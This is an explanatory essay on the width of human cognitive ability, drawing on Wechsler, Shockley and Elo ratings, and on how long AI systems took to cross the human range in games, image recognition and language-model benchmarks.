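For each trait, Wechsler ranked people from lowest to highest and divided the figure for the 999th person in every 1,000 by the figure for the 2nd. He left out the first and last because one freak case or recording error can greatly change an extreme. He avoided the standard deviation because few of his measurements followed a bell curve. The psychologist William Stephenson (1936), reviewing *The Range of Human Capacities*, listed some of the results:

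| Trait | 999th person ÷ 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ less than most of us think. Stephenson agreed that the ratios were strikingly small, and noticed that they were larger for more complex abilities. He was less sure about the numerical patterns Wechsler favored. Many of the ratios seemed to cluster at 1.26 and its powers (1.59, 2.00 and 2.52), and a few years earlier Wechsler had proposed that people differ by at most a factor of 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

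Some of these ratios mean very little. Body temperatures of 36°C and 37.5°C have a ratio of 1.04, but in kelvins the ratio is 1.005. The figure for IQ has a similar problem. In 1935, testers usually calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age, and a year of mental growth at four is a much bigger step than a year at fourteen.

Wechsler's upper cut-off also excludes the top one in 1,000 people. In a world of eight billion, that is eight million people, presumably including anyone like Einstein. His method involves dividing by a low score, which can't be zero, so it works for tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as card sorting, but not for ones like proving theorems.

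Stephenson thought Wechsler could have found much larger ratios if he had looked further. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test for entrance to University College London, and the 2nd and 999th scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He wrote that the ratio could rise into the hundreds with a wider range of people.

His explanation was the time limit on each question. Suppose one person needs 30 seconds for a typical question and another needs 15. If the limit is 25 seconds, the first person gets almost nothing right and the second gets almost everything right. Their scores could differ by almost any factor, even though the second person is only twice as fast.

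### How small advantages multiply

Wechsler believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in output. William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics, suggested how this could happen. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he measured output by publications and found that some researchers produced at least fifty times as much as others. He noted that people differ far less in how fast they run a mile or how many words they can speak in a minute. AI Impacts cites a lower figure from the same work, that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

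The ecologist Brian McGill, in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, describes the explanation he found most useful. To publish a paper, a researcher has to:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it effectively
3. recognize a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with any changes the journal wants.

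If a researcher has some chance of getting through each step, their rate of publication is proportional to the product of all eight chances. Someone whose chance at every step is 1.3 times the average is 1.69 times as likely as average to get through two steps, 2.9 times as likely to get through four, and about 8 times as likely to get through all eight (1.3⁸ ≈ 8.2). Shockley's own example was a researcher 50% above average at each step, who would publish nearly 26 times as much as the average.

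The person who is 1.3 times better than average at everything and someone who is 1.3 times worse differ by a factor of only 1.69 at each step, but their output differs by a factor of 67. A factor of just 1.63 at each step is enough to produce a fifty-fold difference in output, and that is smaller than most of the ratios Wechsler found for abilities. Shockley's wide range of output is therefore compatible with Wechsler's narrow range of abilities.

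The range of output depends on whether the same people are good at every step. Suppose Wechsler's ratio is 2.5 for each of the eight skills. If everyone had the same rank in all eight, the ratio for output would be 2.5⁸, or about 1,500. If the skills were unrelated, most people would be good at some and bad at others, and the ratio would be only about 13. (On a logarithmic scale, output is the sum of eight unrelated quantities, so it varies √8 times as much as one of them, and 2.5^√8 is about 13.) Shockley's fifty lies between these figures, which is consistent with partly correlated skills.

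Multiplying many independent factors also produces the pattern Shockley found, in which most researchers publish little and a few publish a great deal. Statisticians call it a log-normal distribution, because the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. But other processes lead to similar distributions, so the pattern doesn't prove that the eight steps are the cause.

Several of McGill's readers preferred the explanation that early success leads to more success. A researcher who publishes early gets money, students and collaborators, all of which make the next paper easier. Suppose two equally able researchers start with the same output, but one wins an early grant and increases output by 20% a year, while the other manages 10%. After twenty years, the first produces nearly six times as much a year. McGill conceded that this might be true but hoped it wasn't, because the eight steps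 at least give a researcher something to work on.

Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) studied this kind of cumulative advantage in 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people in research, entertainment, politics, sport, sales, manufacturing and other fields. They examined heavy-tailed distributions of output, in which extreme performers are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Because the data cover so many fields, Shockley's finding is unlikely to have been a quirk of 1950s laboratories. But people's abilities may be less unequal than their output, because cumulative advantage can lead two people who started out equal to produce very different amounts.

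### Pay and test scores

In the laboratories Shockley studied, the best researcher might earn 50–100% more than the average one while producing ten times as much, so pay understated the difference in output. AI companies now pay some researchers so much that judging ability by pay is more likely to exaggerate the differences between people. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of the most sought-after researchers at over $30 million a year, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoc. That gap doesn't show that the first group is hundreds of times better at research.

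The essay explains why that doesn't follow, using what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches an enormous market and hiring more people can't make up for lower quality. Few people remember who came second in the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, although Usain Bolt won by only 0.12 seconds, or about 1%.

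Both conditions hold for AI research. One improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users, and companies have enough computing power for only a limited number of experiments. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them, and a superstar from three. A second very good researcher adds little, because they find the same two insights as the first. So the superstar is worth far more to the company despite being only 1.5 times as good on this measure. The essay acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure researchers' quality, so their true range could still be wide, but pay can't show whether it is.

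Ratios between test scores depend heavily on the test, even though scores seem more objective. In one year of the Putnam, a very difficult math competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, according to AI Impacts, which makes the ratio infinite. Adding one 10-point question that everyone could answer would have made those scores 10 and 110, a ratio of 11. Adding ten such questions would have reduced the ratio to 2, without any change in the entrants' mathematical ability.

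AI Impacts also mentions the common belief that some programmers are ten times as productive as others, but says this is debated. The claim is hard to test partly because programming has no obvious unit of output. A good programmer may solve in twenty lines what takes a bad one two hundred, so counting lines would rank the bad one higher. AI Impacts takes large multiples like these as a sign that the range from mediocre to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre. It adds that it isn't clear how common such differences are, or how much of them comes from general ability rather than learning or motivation.

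### What chess ratings measure

Chess has a better unit than most activities because players compete directly and the results are clear. An Elo rating is a number calculated from a player's results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the expected score of player A against player B is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

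R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and each player expects half a point per game. The odds, meaning A's expected score divided by B's, are 10^((R_A − R_B)/400), so every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
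| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 100,000 to 1 |

AI Impacts puts a chess beginner's Elo rating at about 800 and the world champion's at about 2,800. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by 10, so the 2,000-point gap implies odds of 10⁵, or 100,000 to 1, in the champion's favour. Nobody has checked this by playing 100,000 games. It assumes that odds multiply along a chain of players, each somewhat better than the last, which may well fail for players so far apart.

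Odds of winning depend on the length of the contest as well as the players, so even if a chess champion's odds against a beginner are 100,000 to 1, the champion isn't 100,000 times as intelligent, or even 100,000 times as good at chess. If one player wins 60% of games against another and there are no draws, the odds in a single game are 1.5 to 1. In a match of 101 games, the stronger player wins about 98% of the time, so the odds are more than 40 to 1, though neither player has improved. A single chess game is also a long contest, in which a player who chooses slightly better moves has dozens of chances to use that advantage.

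The ratio of the ratings is no more useful. A champion rated 2,800 isn't 3.5 times as good as a beginner rated 800, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would reduce that ratio to 2.1 without changing any of the predictions. And a beginner who gains 400 points in a year of study multiplies their odds against any given opponent by ten, presumably without becoming much more intelligent.

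### The 2023 debate

In 2023, contributors to an online forum used chess to argue about how broad the range of human cognition is. The person who started the debate thought Yudkowsky's diagram was a poor fit for mathematics, programming, writing, music and many games. In these fields, the median person often seemed much closer to a complete beginner, or to someone acting at random, than to the best in the world. The median person, like a chimpanzee, can't contribute usefully to an open problem in physics.

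One critic pointed out that this last example was circular. People call a problem open when even the best humans haven't solved it, so most people would fail at it however narrow the human range was. The person who started the discussion accepted the objection, but still thought a median person's contribution to mathematical research in general would be closer to the least able person's than to the most able person's.

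Another commenter extended the objection into a rough theory. Most mental tasks require some minimum ability, below which everyone fails. People find a task interesting when that minimum falls within the human range, because they take easier tasks for granted and rarely attempt impossible ones. If so, the tasks that come to mind as tests of intelligence tend to exaggerate how much people differ. Wechsler's method had the opposite bias, because it left out any task that many people can't do.

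The longest exchange was about chess. The person who opened the discussion claimed that the gap between Magnus Carlsen, then the top-rated player, and the median person was 10 to 1,000 times as large as the gap between the median person and a "dumb" one. The commenter who had proposed the minimum-ability theory suggested rough ratings of 0 for the worst player, 1,000 for the median player and 2,850 for Carlsen. These ratings put Carlsen 1,850 points above the median player and the median player 1,000 points above the worst, so the first gap is less than twice the second.

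The person who opened the discussion replied that ratings are logarithmic and converted them to odds. The lower gap, 1,000 points, became about 316 to 1. The upper gap, the 1,850 points between the median player and Carlsen, became about 42,000 to 1, which makes it 133 times as large. The commenter accepted the arithmetic but objected that it makes little sense to call one gap 133 times as large as another when it covers less than twice as many rating points.

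The commenter also gave the example of a player who gains 50 rating points by practising puzzles and another 50 by studying openings. Most people would say the player has improved twice as much as after the puzzles alone, which matches the ratings, because 100 is twice 50. But the first 50 points multiply the player's odds of winning by 1.33 and the full 100 by 1.78, which makes the total gain look only a third larger.

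This is a convincing case for using ratings to place players on a line. The opener's basic claim still holds in a milder form, since the median player is nearer to the worst player than to Carlsen. The figures also overstate the median person's ability, because that person doesn't play chess. The commenter guessed that if everyone first had a month of casual practice, the worst would be rated near 0 and the median around 800.

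### Training and general ability

In the strongest reply to the opener, a participant argued that training, rather than intelligence, largely determines how well the median person does at such tasks. A thousand years ago the median person couldn't write or do arithmetic, and schooling changed that without changing people's brains. Others added that people specialize. Someone slightly better at chess than their friends may enjoy it more, play more and pull further ahead, while a friend with the same general ability spends those hours on music. The opener agreed that training and specialization probably explained more of the huge gaps than innate general ability did.

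Memory for digits varies little among untrained adults, but the range becomes very wide when memory champions are included. One commenter noted that most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, with a standard deviation of less than one digit, while people who train in memory techniques can learn to recall hundreds.

Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* points out that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what people can do now, although the word suggests the most they could ever do. His ratios therefore combine differences in ability with differences in practice, which the word "capacity" obscures. Elo ratings and Shockley's publication counts also combine the two.

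One way to separate them is to give everyone an unfamiliar task and count how many attempts each person needs to learn it. A participant in the debate found a 1960s psychology experiment that did this with people and other primates, who had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects.

| Group | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 760 |
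| Fastest humans | 138 |

The children needed 622 more trials than the fastest humans, and the chimpanzees needed 550 more than the children. The gap between the humans is much wider by ratio: the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the fastest humans, while the chimpanzees needed 1.7 times as many as the children. This is a single old experiment on one simple task, and young children aren't a fair stand-in for the least able adults. The fastest humans may also have had more practice, from meeting similar puzzles before. Still, testing the narrow-range claim requires this kind of evidence, and the result on this task goes against the claim.

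Equal practice wouldn't necessarily make people more alike, either. If one person learns twice as much from each lesson as another, a hundred lessons will leave them much further apart than one lesson did. How widely people differ therefore depends on how much practice they get, even when everyone gets the same amount.

For simple abilities that almost everyone has, measured in units such as seconds or cards sorted, the best people are perhaps two to four times as good as the worst. For long tasks that combine many skills, and for skills that take years to learn, the ratio can be fifty or more, and it has no upper limit on a test where many people score zero. None of these figures is the true width of human intelligence. But an AI competing with a chess champion has to match what the champion has learned as well as their natural ability, so a machine may still take a long time to cross a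 range that comes mostly from training.

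## How long machines took to cross the human range in games and image recognition

Researchers at AI Impacts have estimated how long AI took to cross the human range on several tasks. In games, it usually took decades.

### Six crossings

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years below the human range | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at beginner level | 2006: a program's rating passes every human's | about 0 | about 49 |
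| Go | By 1987: programs are better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | under 19 | over 30 |
| Draughts | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: Chinook draws with the world champion | about 4 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 0 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012: a network beats untrained people | 2015: a network beats a trained person | over 14 | 3 |
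| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: a program is just below eye doctors | 2016: a program is level with eye doctors | unknown | about 10 as stated, 20 by the dates |

Chess has the most detailed record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program with a beginner's Elo rating of about 800 in 1957. Moravec gave no source for this. Another graph shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, which is hard to believe because Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game in 1951, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

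The best-known date for the end of the crossing in chess is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts chose 2006 because winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is stronger overall. That year the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, above Kasparov's 2,851 and the record 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. Ending the crossing at Deep Blue's win would shorten it to 40 years. Progress was fairly steady, and between 1984 and 2018 the top program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once.

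The Go dates are rougher. Early programs didn't play in rated tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about them. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. A version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could beat Ke in more than 11% of games, the October version would beat him more often than not.

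Christopher Strachey's draughts program first ran in 1951, and Arthur Samuel showed a better one on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* reports that in 1994 Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook was probably close to the best human by then, but the unfinished match makes 1994 a doubtful date for superhuman play.

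In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), Korzekwa thinks programs could beat new players at StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, as soon as it came out in 1998. He bases this on an impression he got from people who write such programs. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Korzekwa labels this level "superhuman" in his table, but Komincz ranked only about 13th in that year's championship circuit, and the match was played in StarCraft II, the sequel to the 1998 game. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa reports that many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person.

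ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the test, a person or program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020), five people tried this without training, and their median error rate was 19%. An annotator who had learned many of the categories got 5.1% wrong. The network AlexNet got 15.3% wrong in 2012, and a later network got 4.5% wrong in 2015.

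The margin over the annotator is small. The annotator labelled 1,500 images and got about 77 wrong (5.1%), so chance alone could easily have moved the error rate by half a percentage point. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that about 6% of ImageNet's own labels are also wrong. It dates beginner level to 2013 and superhuman performance to 2017, when a program made half as many errors as people, so even by its dates the crossing took only four years.

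Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage from high blood sugar, which doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compared programs only with ophthalmologists, who on average detected 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of people without the disease. A program from 1996 detected 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, and Google's 2016 program detected 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson estimates that programs took about ten years to cross the human range, although these two are twenty years apart. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on images from 23,724 American veterans. Their detection rates ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

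The time varied widely in other games. In limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, programs took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable, based on the dates in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, puts backgammon at about two decades. Progress was much faster in Atari video games. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, found that AI was roughly level with people only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, its average score was around six times the human level.

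### How much depends on the milestones

Four of the six tasks are games. Each study defines its milestones differently. In chess, a beginner is someone who knows the rules and has a rating, while the ImageNet beginners were a few of the researchers' friends. The retinopathy study starts just below the level of specialists, so it covers only the top of the human range.

The upper milestones aren't comparable either. Millions of people play chess and the best train for decades, but nobody competes to label photographs. If people did, the best might make far fewer mistakes than the annotator, in which case machines would have taken longer than three years to cross the human range on ImageNet.

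In Yudkowsky's picture, AI spends a long time at the level of animals and then passes humans quickly. Game programs appear to have done the opposite, spending almost no time below the human range and decades inside it. The short time below the range is weak evidence against his picture, though, because a chess program has hardly any room to be worse than a human. Mice can't play chess, as Slate Star Codex points out, and the worst human players may be close to as bad as possible.

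Image recognition is a fairer test than games because mice and chimpanzees can also see. The figures resemble Yudkowsky's picture, with over 14 years below the human range and 3 inside it, but they depend on the starting date. AI Impacts counted from 1998, when researchers developed an early image-recognition network. Counting from 2010, when the ImageNet contest began, gives 2 years below the range and 3 inside it.

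### Faster computers and better algorithms

Some of the crossing time was spent waiting for faster computers. Grace estimates that a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles. If hardware doubled every two years, it doubled about 25 times in the 49 years chess programs took to cross the human range, which would account for roughly 750 to 1,500 of the 2,100 points they gained. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes a similar share of progress, 30–50%, to hardware and the rest to better algorithms.

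A commenter on Slate Star Codex explained why such rapid growth in computing power brought only steady gains. Early programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. If each position allows 30 moves, searching one move deeper means examining 30 times as many positions. Without shortcuts, searching one move deeper therefore takes about five doublings of computing power, or ten years. Human experts examine far fewer sequences because they have learned which ones to ignore.

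Better algorithms could have made the crossing shorter. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, so hardware capable of beating Kasparov was on sale three years before Deep Blue, a supercomputer, beat him. Crossing times also depend on when people start working on a problem. If everyone had ignored chess until recently and then found Stockfish's algorithm, the first serious program might have been superhuman.

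### AlphaGo's last stretch

AlphaGo is the best evidence that machines can cross part of the human range very quickly. In 1997, the leading Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015. The next steps took months. Except for Crazy Stone's, the ratings below come from a tournament among programs at DeepMind, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The rounded figure for Crazy Stone, an older program, comes from a chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017).

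| Program | Elo rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | about 1,900 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion 5–0, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 |

Go programs took at least 28 years to get from beginner level to beating the European champion. In the fifteen months after that win, AlphaGo gained about 1,700 Elo points and went on to win sixty straight games against the best players in the world.

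Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol that people were too surprised by its progress. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. The smallest, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than existing programs. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only a year or two early.

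Hardware explains the 2015 jump better than it explains the later gains. AlphaGo Lee used 48 of Google's specialized chips to play, while AlphaGo Master used four and was over 1,000 Elo points stronger. Better algorithms and training evidently mattered a great deal to those later gains.

Brundage also suggested that humans may occupy a fairly small band of possible skill, because adding hardware to the same program raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same algorithm might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

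AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range even faster. It started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The person who opened the 2023 forum debate *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* refused to count this as a crossing, because programs had reached the level of weak humans decades earlier. They conceded, however, that AlphaGo Zero's progress might be the better guide to future AI.

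People took 30 years to find a method that worked, and one run of that method took 33 hours. If developers find a method for general AI while their systems are still below human level, those systems could cross the human range quickly, as AlphaGo Zero did. If developers have to discover a series of improvements while their systems are inside the human range, the crossing could happen more slowly, as it did in chess.

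### People use little of their brains on chess

Alexander considered several ways to reconcile the slow crossings with the narrow-range claim. One was that people use only a tiny part of their brain's capacity on artificial tasks. As an analogy, he imagined a girl whose parents have locked her gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it does only a couple of operations per second even though the computer is powerful.

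Brains may have capacity that people can't easily apply to every task. They do the difficult calculations needed to catch a ball, but most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Two people with nearly equal brains could differ enormously at chess because one has found a way to apply more of that capacity to the game.

Moravec (1998) used an early form of this idea in *ROBOT*. He estimated that Deep Blue's chess chips had about 3% of the brain's processing power, and thought it plausible that Kasparov, but hardly anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. The figure is shaky because later algorithms needed about a hundredth of the computing power, so the same reasoning would now give Kasparov an efficiency of about 0.03%.

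The explanation implies that machines should cross the range quickly on tasks that brains are built for. ImageNet fits fairly well because recognizing objects is such a task, although brains are less suited to telling similar dog breeds apart. Alexander gave driving as a counterexample, since it relies on recognizing objects and coordinating movement. In 2017, it seemed to him that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

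Self-driving cars have since improved. Waymo opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. The company reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. However, Waymo produced these figures itself and chose where to operate, and beating the average driver is easier than beating the best one. Even on a generous reading, cars spent years inside the human range. That is much less time than chess programs spent there, but too long for a task on which people supposedly differ very little.

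### Superhuman and subhuman at once

Alexander also suggested that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which averages out to overall performance within the human range. He thought self-driving cars, for example, already had better reflexes than human drivers and never got lost, but handled ice and animals on the road badly.

Driving supports this explanation more than it supports the one about unused capacity. Suppose a person crashes once in 500,000 miles. A self-driving car never crashes in ordinary traffic, but it meets something strange every 10,000 miles and crashes one time in 50 when it does, so it also crashes once in 500,000 miles. The car matches the person's overall record by being better in ordinary traffic and worse in strange situations. Making its reflexes even faster won't improve that record, because all its crashes come from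 strange situations, which are rare and therefore slow to learn from.

The other tasks show the same unevenness. After Deep Blue's win, people were still better than computers at parts of chess, and a person and a computer working together could beat either alone. AlphaGo Zero learned only late in its training to play ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early. On ImageNet, people confused similar breeds of dog, while the network that first beat them failed on pictures that required understanding context.

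Alexander accepted all this but still found it odd that the average landed inside the human range so often. A commenter, alexsloat, suggested that people compare themselves with machines only where both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest at compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win easily, or at charming voters, which it would have lost badly.

This selection effect is a serious problem for the evidence on crossing times. Tasks attract contests, ratings and historians while machines are within the human range, so a crossing that takes only a few months may leave no record. The surviving records therefore come disproportionately from slow crossings. Grace lists arithmetic, for example, among the tasks where machines went from subhuman to superhuman quickly, but there was no famous contest between people and adding machines. The chess crossing was still as long as the records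 show, but they are weak evidence that most crossings take decades.

### A range that really is wide

Alexander's remaining explanation was that the human range is wide, as on his "Zoological IQ" scale. This fits chess, Go and driving without a separate reason for each, but it fits the quick crossings badly. If people differ enormously in general intelligence, machines should also have taken a long time to cross the human range on Atari games and ImageNet, unless those tasks depend little on general intelligence. That may well be true of Atari games and ImageNet, but it may also be true of chess.

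Machines' uneven abilities, combined with selection, therefore seem the best of these explanations, because they account for slow crossings, quick ones and the long delay with cars. This explanation neither confirms nor refutes the narrow-range claim, since a machine with such uneven abilities would stay in the human range for a long time whether that range was narrow or wide.

### What single tasks reveal about general AI

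Grace argued in 2015 that if AI crosses the human range slowly on one task after another, general AI should also take some time to progress from the level of an unskilled worker to that of an AI researcher. She reasoned that combining many skills that each cross the range gradually, and at different times, wouldn't make overall ability rise much faster. She also saw no reason why a more general method should improve faster than a specialized one.

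The argument works best for an AI assembled from separate skills. All the machines in these studies were specialized. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), programs like Deep Blue can't be applied to other problems without significant human effort. Brundage similarly thought AlphaGo showed progress towards general ways of building *narrow* systems. Even a sudden leap at Go is therefore poor evidence that a system that has to do many things well will leap on all of them together.

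General AI could also respond to more computing power differently than chess programs do. Grace used the correlation between brain size and intelligence to estimate, very roughly, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points at chess. At that rate, seven doublings would cover the range from beginner to champion, whereas a chess program gaining 30 to 60 points per doubling would need 35 to 70. She called the correlations behind the estimate problematic, and it extends them far beyond the sizes of real brains, so it only illustrates a possibility. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times are less informative if AI begins to improve itself, because the pace of research would change.

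A reader of Grace's article made the more basic objection that much of a chess champion's lead over a beginner may come from practice. For a forecast of general AI, the reader wanted to know how quickly machines cross the human range when their general training improves but their practice at the task stays the same. The AI Impacts studies can't measure this, because a chess program has no general training to improve.

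## How fast language models have moved through the human range

Unlike chess programs, language models have general training, so since about 2020 researchers have been able to watch a fairly general kind of AI move through the human range. Yudkowsky has said that this has taken longer than he expected.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In the second half of 2025, an X user wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between "village idiot" and "Einstein" had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that AI had spent less than 7% of its 75-year history in the gap, and had arguably reached the bottom of it only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He also said this was one of the few questions on which his peers had clearly bet against him, and that he had won the bet.

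Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, so Yudkowsky was probably counting from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The share would be much larger if measured by effort instead of time, because AI research used far more people and computers in those five years than in earlier decades. As a hypothetical example, if spending on AI had doubled every two years throughout its history, the last five years would account for about 82% of all spending.

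Readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always taken the 2008 diagram to be about the space above Einstein, and they couldn't see how language models were relevant to that. One forum member had read his reply as an admission about time, but withdrew that reading and apologized for being sloppy. Yudkowsky answered that this first reading was correct. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a "village idiot" to seeming like Einstein, and that he wasn't conceding anything about the space above Einstein.

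He had said something similar in a 2023 interview, that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He thought the mistake was predictable. An AI with every human capability is easier to imagine than one with only some, so he hadn't thought enough about the period in between.

Also in 2023, a forum user derived a dated prediction from the diagram. If GPT-2 (2019) was roughly as intelligent as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) was above the "village idiot", AI had crossed the larger gap in four years. By Yudkowsky's spacing, it should then have matched Einstein within about another year. It didn't, which is evidence against the diagram's spacing, but the test is rough because nobody knows how to compare GPT-2 with a chimpanzee.

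### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky didn't name the bet he had won, but it was almost certainly the one with Paul Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He thought there was less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%.

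Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. A gold medal for an AI would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because he had considered it twice as likely as Christiano had (16% against 8%). If no AI had managed it, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano first suggested that observers might give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of his own after a gold medal, but he backed away from this because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

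In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly the threshold for gold. Traders on prediction markets had thought this unlikely, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later worked on OpenAI's system, had predicted that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a set of much easier competition problems, and he thought everyone else's forecasts were too optimistic.

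Yudkowsky won, but the bet has little to do with the width of the human range. It concerned when AI would reach one high level, and measuring how long AI takes to cross the range also requires the date it reached the bottom. Christiano had written beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and didn't bear much on "deep facts about intelligence". He did say that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on a slow, smooth increase in scale.

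### Five measurements

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar exam | GPT-3.5: about 10th percentile | GPT-4, 2023: about 90th percentile | People who sat the exam |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2024: 28 of 42 points | 2025: 35 of 42 points | The contestants |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level problems) | July 2025: about 5% | September 2026: 97.6% | None |
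| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | March 2026: 0.5% | September 2026: 62.7% | People can solve every game |
| METR time horizon (length of task) | GPT-4, 2023: 3.5 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: at least 16 hours | Time that skilled people need |

Only the bar exam and Olympiad results rank a model against people, and those ranks depend on which people it is compared with. The bar exam figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and seem to show models crossing most of the range of would-be lawyers in one generation. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) pointed out that GPT-4's 90th-percentile rank came from a comparison with February candidates, many of whom had failed the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

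OpenAI's report also placed GPT-4 below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The same model was therefore near the bottom of the human range on one test and well above the middle on another.

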